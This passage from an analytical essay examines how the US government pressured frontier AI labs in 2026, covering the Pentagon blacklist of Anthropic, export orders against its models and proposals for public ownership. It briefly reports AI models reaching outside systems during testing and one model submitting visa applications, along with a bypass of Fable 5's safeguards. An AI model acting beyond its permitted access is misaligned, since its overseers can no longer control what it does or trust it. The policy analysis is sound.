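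The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. In effect, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the government-wide ban and the order to all military contractors to shun Anthropic were unlawful.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier supports the company's reading of the statute in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on November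 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did refusal bring the punishment?

The comparison between firms supports the case for cooperation. All the labs dealt with the same department in the same months, and only the one that refused was punished, while those that accepted were not. The comparison also counts against the idea that conduct hardly matters, since labs with broadly similar models were treated completely differently within days.

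It is harder to say which part of Anthropic's conduct mattered. If the appeals court is right, the company suffered for rejecting a contract term, and a lab can protect itself by signing. If Lin is right, the department could accept the limits but not public argument about them, and a lab that refused quietly might only have lost the contract. OpenAI's experience fits Lin's explanation fairly well, because the company obtained wording on surveillance while its chief executive was publicly deferring to the government. It also fits the appeals court's explanation, because OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use term.

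Political hostility is a third possible cause. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Amodei told staff that the company was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump and had supported regulation. A lab with allies in the White House might have received a milder response for refusing the same two uses. Not everyone in the administration shared the Pentagon's view. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

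One firm's refusal under one administration is not enough to separate these causes. Anthropic, the only lab to refuse, also argued its case in public and had poor relations with the president. A second lab that refused quietly, or the same dispute under another president, would be much more informative.

Even signing might not have given Anthropic lasting protection. In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin treated this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. Lin may have read too much into a legal argument devised after the fact, because Michael was plainly still willing to sign a deal on March 4. But the same worry applies to any supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports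 that at the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". A lawful-use clause does not make OpenAI's or Google's next model easier to inspect, so those labs depend on officials continuing to trust them.

### Did earlier cooperation make things worse?

Critics start from the fact that Anthropic had been an unusually willing supplier. It had accepted 18 months of vetting, built special models and given up most of its restrictions. This cooperation earned it no tolerance when it refused to give up the remaining ones. Hegseth praised Claude and then threatened Anthropic in the same meeting, and Anthropic's past service appears in the record mainly as evidence used by its lawyers.

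Cooperation had also led the Pentagon to rely on Claude. The six-month phase-out and the president's threat to enforce it show that officials could not stop using Claude immediately. They would have had little reason to threaten compulsion against a lab whose models they did not use. If Anthropic had never sold to the military, the January memorandum would have affected only other companies.

But dependence restrained the state as well. It had to keep using a supplier it called a danger to national security, and Lin counted that kind of inconsistency against the government. Because of Anthropic's technical lead, other parts of the government also wanted Mythos within weeks of the ban. The critics also lack a good comparison, because every lab in the table had agreed to work with the Pentagon. The case therefore cannot show how the government would have treated a frontier lab that had never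 agreed to do so. Such a lab might have avoided the dispute, or it might have faced the same demand later with fewer supporters in the defense agencies.

The dispute gives little support to the critics' stronger claim, that tools built through cooperation make later control easier. Michael's memorandum did not rely on anything government testers had found in Claude. The department used a 2018 procurement law, FASCSA, and an older law on supply-chain sabotage, and both existed before any frontier lab sold a model to the military. The precedent supports the claim better, because the appeals court's reading of FASCSA came out of a contract dispute and now gives the department a power over every other lab that sells to it.

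### Exclusion instead of seizure

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic and then chose to exclude it, which neither view plainly predicts. If cooperation prevents nationalization, Anthropic's refusal should have moved officials toward ownership, but in Lin's account of the talks nobody proposed taking over the company. If dependence leads to control, officials should have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, but they did so only for a transition period.

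The Pentagon probably made this choice in large part because it had other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI were willing to accept its terms, so it could give up Claude fairly easily. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and wrote that the audience would presumably be other AI companies and defense contractors. On that view, the exclusion was partly a way to discourage the remaining suppliers from resisting the Pentagon's terms.

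Distrust also made compulsion less attractive. If officials feared that Anthropic might tamper with a future model, forcing it to build one would have been their worst option. They could instead avoid the company's models or put their own people in charge of making them. Avoiding the models was easy in 2026, but the Anthropic case doesn't show what officials would do if the lab they distrusted had a long lead.

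### The objection from private property

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, thought the Pentagon could reasonably reject a supplier's limits, but he argues that punishing a company for refusing a contract threatens private property. Owning something normally includes the right to decide whether to sell it and on what terms. A company that faces ruin for refusing has lost much of that right, even if it remains privately owned. Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation both joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

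The government's best answer is that it was acting as a customer. No company has a right to military contracts, and a buyer may set terms as strict as it likes. The appeals court largely took this approach, treating the case as a decision by the department about what to allow into its supply chain. In its April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

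That answer justifies the exclusion, but not the rest of what the government did. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying, but ordinarily can't order thousands of other companies to stop too. Hegseth's public order tried to do that, so Ball's objection fully applies to it. The narrower exclusion is a harder case because it leaves Anthropic free to sell to everyone else, but still attaches a national security warning to the company's name, when officials could have ended the contract without one.

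The objection also applies to the labs that accepted. They remain private and unpunished, but their owners' right to refuse a sale is less valuable than it was before February 2026.

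## Who decides when a model is released

Whoever decides when a model is released also decides whether hospitals, banks and foreign companies can use it. This is a broader power than the Pentagon has as a customer, since others can keep using a model after the Pentagon stops buying it. At the start of 2026, the American labs made release decisions themselves. By July, officials had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their best models from most customers, Anthropic through a binding order and OpenAI through a request.

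### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it had no plans for a general release. Nothing on the public record suggests that an official had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic) says the general-purpose model had already found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

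Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that it wanted users to eventually deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", once safeguards could block the most dangerous outputs. Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

Two sources told Axios (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026) in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and one said that its use was spreading within the Department of War. The NSA is part of that department, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only weeks earlier. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, though most other organizations with access were using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses.

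Officials then wanted a say over who else received Mythos. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organizations, for a total of roughly 120, because of security concerns and because it suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied any shortage and said it was discussing new partners with the government, as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). No law gave the White House an obvious way to enforce its objection. By June about 200 firms had access, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Officials may have changed their minds, but Anthropic was by then negotiating with the government over a customer list it had drawn up alone.

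### An order that rejects licensing

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on models like Mythos. It would have let labs voluntarily share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release. On May 21 President Trump called off the signing hours before it was due to happen, telling reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the presidential adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. A source told Semafor that OpenAI had supported the draft.

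Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), but it cut the early-access window to 30 days. The lobbying therefore seems to have won the labs a shorter window and a delay of less than two weeks.

Section 3 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates the voluntary channel. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30 days of government access come before the model's release to those partners.

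The same section rejects licensing, but more narrowly than most summaries suggest. Nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot treat section 3 itself as a licensing power. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. A lab that declines to use the new channel could still face an order from an agency under another statute.

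*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the institutions it would create, including NSA testing and a government-run review window. Agencies had 60 days to design these, but the first serious disagreement over a release came after only 10 days.

### The June 12 shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of Glasswing partners. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. On June 10 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research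 (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

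Commerce used its power over exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation required for a new regulation. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never applied export controls to an AI model in this way. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

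The legal basis was doubtful in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, yet applied the restriction to the whole world. It also questions whether sending a prompt and receiving a reply gives a person any controlled technology. The model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that a foreign lab can train its own model on millions of replies, a practice called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. A customer sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the order a week later.

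The two sides also gave different accounts of why it was needed. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official likewise said the administration had tried and failed to get a pause, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement that day. The company described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had received only verbal evidence.

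In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought this order had a more plausible legal footing than the supply-chain-risk designation, but criticized it as a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. No published rule determined how serious a bypass had to be before the government could withdraw a model, or what a lab had to do to get it back. He argued that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide the standards and the process.

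Private talks decided the matter instead. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile, which reportedly helped. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

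Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the original alarm was excessive. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small, older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reports that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the alarm was excessive, though outsiders could check its finding about weaker models.

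Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, set aside computing power for government research and quickly report serious bypasses of those safeguards. Some of this continued existing work, and none of it was legally required. But Anthropic made the promises in the same announcement that reported the end of the order, so it is hard to regard them as entirely voluntary.

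Anthropic also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the kind of standard Rozenshtein had found missing. The standard would score a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Officials might score it differently, and the proposal leaves open who would settle such a disagreement.

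### OpenAI accepts a request

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and sent officials the names of proposed customers. After receiving their feedback, it began a preview on June 26 for the customers who were approved.

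OpenAI called the staggered rollout voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". By the company's measure, the model was not in the most dangerous class. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one.

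After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A source told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. That accurately described the June 2 order. But two weeks before the launch, OpenAI had seen the government shut down a rival's models after the rival reportedly turned down a request.

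Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". The labs disliked it too. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written review process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### What created the gate

| 2026 | What officials wanted | What the lab did | Could it refuse? |
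|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | No known request | Anthropic withheld Mythos and chose its users | Nothing to refuse |
| Late April | No expansion of Mythos to about 70 more organizations | Anthropic kept negotiating, and about 200 firms had access by June | Yes |
| Before June 12 | A fix for Fable 5 or its withdrawal | Anthropic refused, by the administration's account | Yes, but a binding order followed |
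| June 12 | No foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic complied and shut both down worldwide | No |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 for approved partners only | OpenAI agreed | On paper |

Critics of accommodation would point to the top row. Paul Triolo argues that Anthropic conceded the premise of state control by withholding Mythos, and the events of June give his argument some support. Code that a small, older model could also write would not normally alarm a cabinet department. Officials probably reacted as they did because Fable 5 was the public version of a model that Anthropic had two months earlier called too dangerous for the public. Amodei had also just asked for the government to have the power to block releases, so Anthropic could dispute the facts and the procedure but not the government's right to such a power.

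But officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though the company had reported that the model fell short of its most serious cyber threshold. They had reason not to rely on that classification. OpenAI had called the model competitive with Mythos on an important cybersecurity test, and Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms and supported the May draft. Since a favored lab and a disfavored one faced restrictions within two weeks of each other, the most likely common cause is their models' abilities. The cases are not fully independent, though, because the Anthropic order made both officials and OpenAI more cautious about the next launch.

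Voluntary testing did less to create the release gate than critics might expect. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the launch went ahead. Amazon raised the alarm. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, concludes that cloud companies may become quasi-regulators, since a few of them host the models and can take their concerns straight to officials. Testing mattered more at the end, when CAISI's work helped both labs get their models back on the market. This shortened the restrictions, but it also made government tests look like the normal way to get restrictions lifted.

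Earlier cooperation did not give the government its legal authority either. Commerce relied on export rules under a 2018 statute, passed before any lab had a frontier model to show the government. But the episode does undermine the hope that voluntary arrangements will hold when something unexpected happens. Anthropic had spent weeks helping officials develop the approach behind the June 2 order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration bypassed it because of a single third-party report.

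The order also applied to a company that was cooperating on testing while fighting the Pentagon over military use, so retaliation is a reasonable suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic, and officials reportedly planned no similar controls for other models with comparable cyber skills. But Commerce had a specific report to act on, it reached a settlement within three weeks, and the White House then asked OpenAI for restraint too. The feud may have made officials quicker to issue an order, but it doesn't explain why they wanted restraint from both labs.

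The labs' conduct seems to have affected how much disruption they faced more than whether the state controlled their releases. OpenAI kept its approved customers and waited 13 days for a full launch. Anthropic lost every user of both models for two weeks and Fable's public users for longer. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, noted that the shutdown also hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. This fits the modest case for cooperation, that a willing lab gets better terms. It offers little support for the idea that a willing lab escapes control, since OpenAI let officials vet its customers.

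### The September accord

By September the worry had shifted from people misusing the models to the models acting on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

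The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

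None of these layers gives officials a say over a release, and the audit reports go to the board, not to the government. The accord therefore did not resolve the question raised in June. It also created no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The promises had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company promised to announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, when the internal teams and auditors are also due. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

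It is unclear whether the accord spared the labs stricter government control. They signed at a time of public pressure. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A public promise of audits gave the White House an answer to that worry. But Trump may never have intended to impose stricter control. He had resisted binding rules well before the accord, and in May he dropped even a voluntary order because he thought it went too far. Political support may also explain the lack of binding rules. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president.

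The argument that the accord prepares the way for law is stronger. Voluntary steps can become minimum requirements, and six companies will already have auditors, written standards and board committees when Congress or a less sympathetic president considers a binding rule. Some signatories would welcome one. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Anthropic had asked in June for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. For Anthropic, a statute with published standards would be better than a letter with a 90-minute deadline.

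Such a law would bind the labs without giving the state any ownership of them. Meanwhile, the task force has also acted outside the accord. In October an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and the incident prompted the task force's first formal "action", as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic in March and attended the December meeting where Anthropic and the other five companies accepted their deadlines.

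## Proposals for the state to own part or all of the labs

Contracts, export orders and safety pledges gave the state more influence over the labs in 2026, but no shares in them. That year the president, a senator, several commentators and OpenAI proposed that the public own part or all of the leading labs. Their proposals range from a donated 5 percent stake to seizure without payment. The government had recent experience with ownership, having spent a year acquiring stakes in other companies.

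### How grants to Intel became shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offers chipmakers federal money to build factories in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants under it. The government had promised another $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies. President Trump then asked for a stake in the company in return. eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker* quotes him as saying he told Intel, "I think you should pay us 10 percent of your company."

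On August 22 Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9 percent of the company, according to Xinhua's *Intel, Trump administration reach agreement on stake investment* (2025). The government funded the $8.9 billion purchase with grants it had promised Intel but not yet paid. S&P Global noted that the deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

The government's Intel shares carry few rights. They have votes, but the government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the shares would be non-voting, yet Trump announced that the country "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL". The government also received a five-year warrant, an option to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share. BetaNews' *US government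 to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* explains that the option applies only if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. So even a passive stake can discourage a specific decision, here the sale of Intel's factories.

The deal that increased the state's ownership of Intel also reduced its contractual control over the company. It canceled terms of the earlier $2.2 billion grant that had let officials reclaim money or share in profits. "Grants have strings that these stocks don't," Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) observed.

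Many similar deals followed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes them, keeps a tally. In February 2026, Lincicome counted direct stakes in 12 private firms (*The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, 2026). By August, the tally had reached 31 equity deals in industries including steel, minerals, nuclear power and quantum computing (Lincicome, *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, 2026). Although the first figure counts firms rather than deals, the growth is clear. Congress voted on none of the deals, and the CHIPS Act, which officials cited for more than a dozen of them, does not expressly allow the government to hold shares.

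The US government has owned large stakes in private companies before. By the mid-1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal rescue agency, owned stakes in about half the nation's banks. But since the 1950s Washington has typically bought into companies only as part of temporary bailouts, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. Intel was struggling when the government took a stake in it in 2025, but the deal included no plan to sell the shares.

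### Proposals for a partial stake

OpenAI was discussing public ownership of AI companies well before the idea reached Congress. In April 2026 it published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had also been talking privately with Sam Altman for more than a year about a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government.

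Senator Bernie Sanders proposed partial public ownership of AI companies on June 2 and introduced a bill on June 18. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales would give up 50 percent of its stock as a one-time tax. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public received half of the AI business. The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value, or more than $1,000 per American.

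The bill would also give the state real power over the companies. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast all the votes attached to the shares and name representatives to each company's board. One commissioner would have to be an expert in AI safety and another would represent labor. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Many small shareholders never vote, so half the shares would usually be enough for control. The bill would therefore partly nationalize the labs, in the strict sense of the word.

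On June 5, three days after Sanders's announcement, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies. He gave no percentage and did not say what rights the shares would carry. He also said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the shift partly to his supporters' growing anger over job losses and the power of AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a stake. The Intel method would not have worked, because it depended on converting billions of dollars in unpaid grants into shares, and the labs had no such grants.

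On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman thought all the leading AI companies should do the same, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), although it too had once suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Selling shares to a fund at the market price costs a company much less than donating them, so Anthropic could consistently support one and decline the other.

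### Proposals to take over whole labs

In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders argued that the government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* is based on the economics of frontier models, which are very expensive to train and become outdated within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are nearly as good. The labs might therefore fail as investments even though millions of people find their products useful.

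Schneier and Nathan Sanders would split each failed lab in two. Researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and the data centers would operate like public water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay. That pay is a serious weakness, because anyone with a better offer could leave. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would, but think private labs might no longer be able to offer much more.

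A collapse looks less likely now than it did in August, because Anthropic's revenue has kept growing quickly, but companies with rising revenue can still fail. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and calls a public stake in companies losing that much money "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill would forbid using its fund to rescue AI companies.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman proposed nationalizing the AI companies without waiting for a collapse. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on October 30, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not control. His argument is partly about safety. He objects to a draft bill promoted by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than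 $1 billion in damage. After readers took the column for a bailout proposal, he wrote a second piece saying that the owners should get nothing. He admitted he had not known that France paid industry heavily for its nationalizations in the 1980s.

Ackerman hopes to use the Defense Production Act for this. But that law deals with contracts and supplies and does not clearly let a president take a company's shares, least of all without compensation. The law is therefore much better suited to controlling how a lab's models are used than to taking ownership of the lab.

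| Proposal | Share of each lab | Control for the state | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, June 5, 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Sharing AI wealth with the public |
| Sanders, June 18, 2026 | 50%, paid as a tax | Half the votes and board representatives | Jobs, wealth, public control of AI |
| OpenAI, reported July 2, 2026 | 5%, donated | Not specified | Sharing wealth, easing political pressure |
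| Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, August 23, 2026 | All, if the lab fails financially | Full | Keeping useful technology available |
| Ackerman, October 30, 2026 | All, without payment | Full | Jobs, safety, the power of the owners |

### Bills that mention nationalization

Two other proposals in Congress would have officials study nationalization. One is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

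One of the program's tasks would be to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill would not nationalize anything itself, but it would have the same office test models and plan for public ownership, which is close to what critics of cooperation fear from testing programs.

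Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft with a similar program on March 18, 2026. The draft would also direct the Energy Department to study nationalizing AI labs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Her own summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the program but does not mention nationalization, so she does not seem to have considered it a selling point.

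The foundation also doubts that the government could keep the labs' models secure. The Energy Department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers got into a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The foundation concedes that the labs' record is imperfect too, but people who want public ownership to keep dangerous models secure would have to show that the state can guard them better than the labs do.

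### Where the proposals stand

None of these plans is close to becoming law. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. Blackburn published a discussion draft, not a formal bill. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. OpenAI does not seem to have transferred any shares after the summer's talks, and the accord that the labs signed in September dealt with monitoring and audits.

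Forecasts of nationalization come mostly from people with a stake in the outcome. Altman thought it unlikely in March, as Futurism reported, and Palantir's Alex Karp later treated it as almost certain, but neither gave a probability. Polls are not much help either, because they show that people are worried about AI companies, and someone who wants stricter safety rules may not want the government to own the labs.

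### The case against public ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, published an attack on these ideas on June 8. He objects to minority stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as full takeovers, because he thinks they all rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that markets are how people learn which ideas work, because many companies can try and fail. If the government owns part of a lab, in his view, officials have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and companies start putting their effort into pleasing officials.

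Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, a Democrat whom President Carter chose to help fix the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so completely that abolishing it was the only remedy. But the board regulated the airlines and did not own them. The case shows the danger of officials identifying with the companies they oversee, which owning shares could make worse. However, the case is weaker evidence against a fund that holds the same small stake in every lab and has no say in how they are run.

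Thierer's argument about free speech is stronger, because AI models increasingly shape what people read and learn. In 2025 the Trump administration used its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share with veto rights, to stop the company from ending production at an Illinois plant. Officials with similar rights over a lab could pressure it to change how its models answer political questions. But he also describes how the head of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licenses over news coverage he disliked. The government owned no part of those broadcasters, so keeping the labs private would not remove the danger.

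David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned on June 5 that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He feared that America might beat China in AI and end up with a Chinese-style system for scoring its citizens. Trump endorsed public stakes within hours of the warning. The phrase "already sliding" implies that companies and government can merge a good deal without a change of ownership. If so, his warning covers close partnerships as well as public shareholdings.

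Supporters of public ownership reply that it is common in other democracies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point to Volkswagen and Renault, both partly state-owned. They fault the Trump administration mainly for excluding the public from the decision, and see ownership as a way to give people a voice in how AI changes their work. Thierer would rather use taxes and general rules for that. Taxes could share out the money, but they would not let the public vote on what a lab builds, which is half of what Sanders wants from public ownership.

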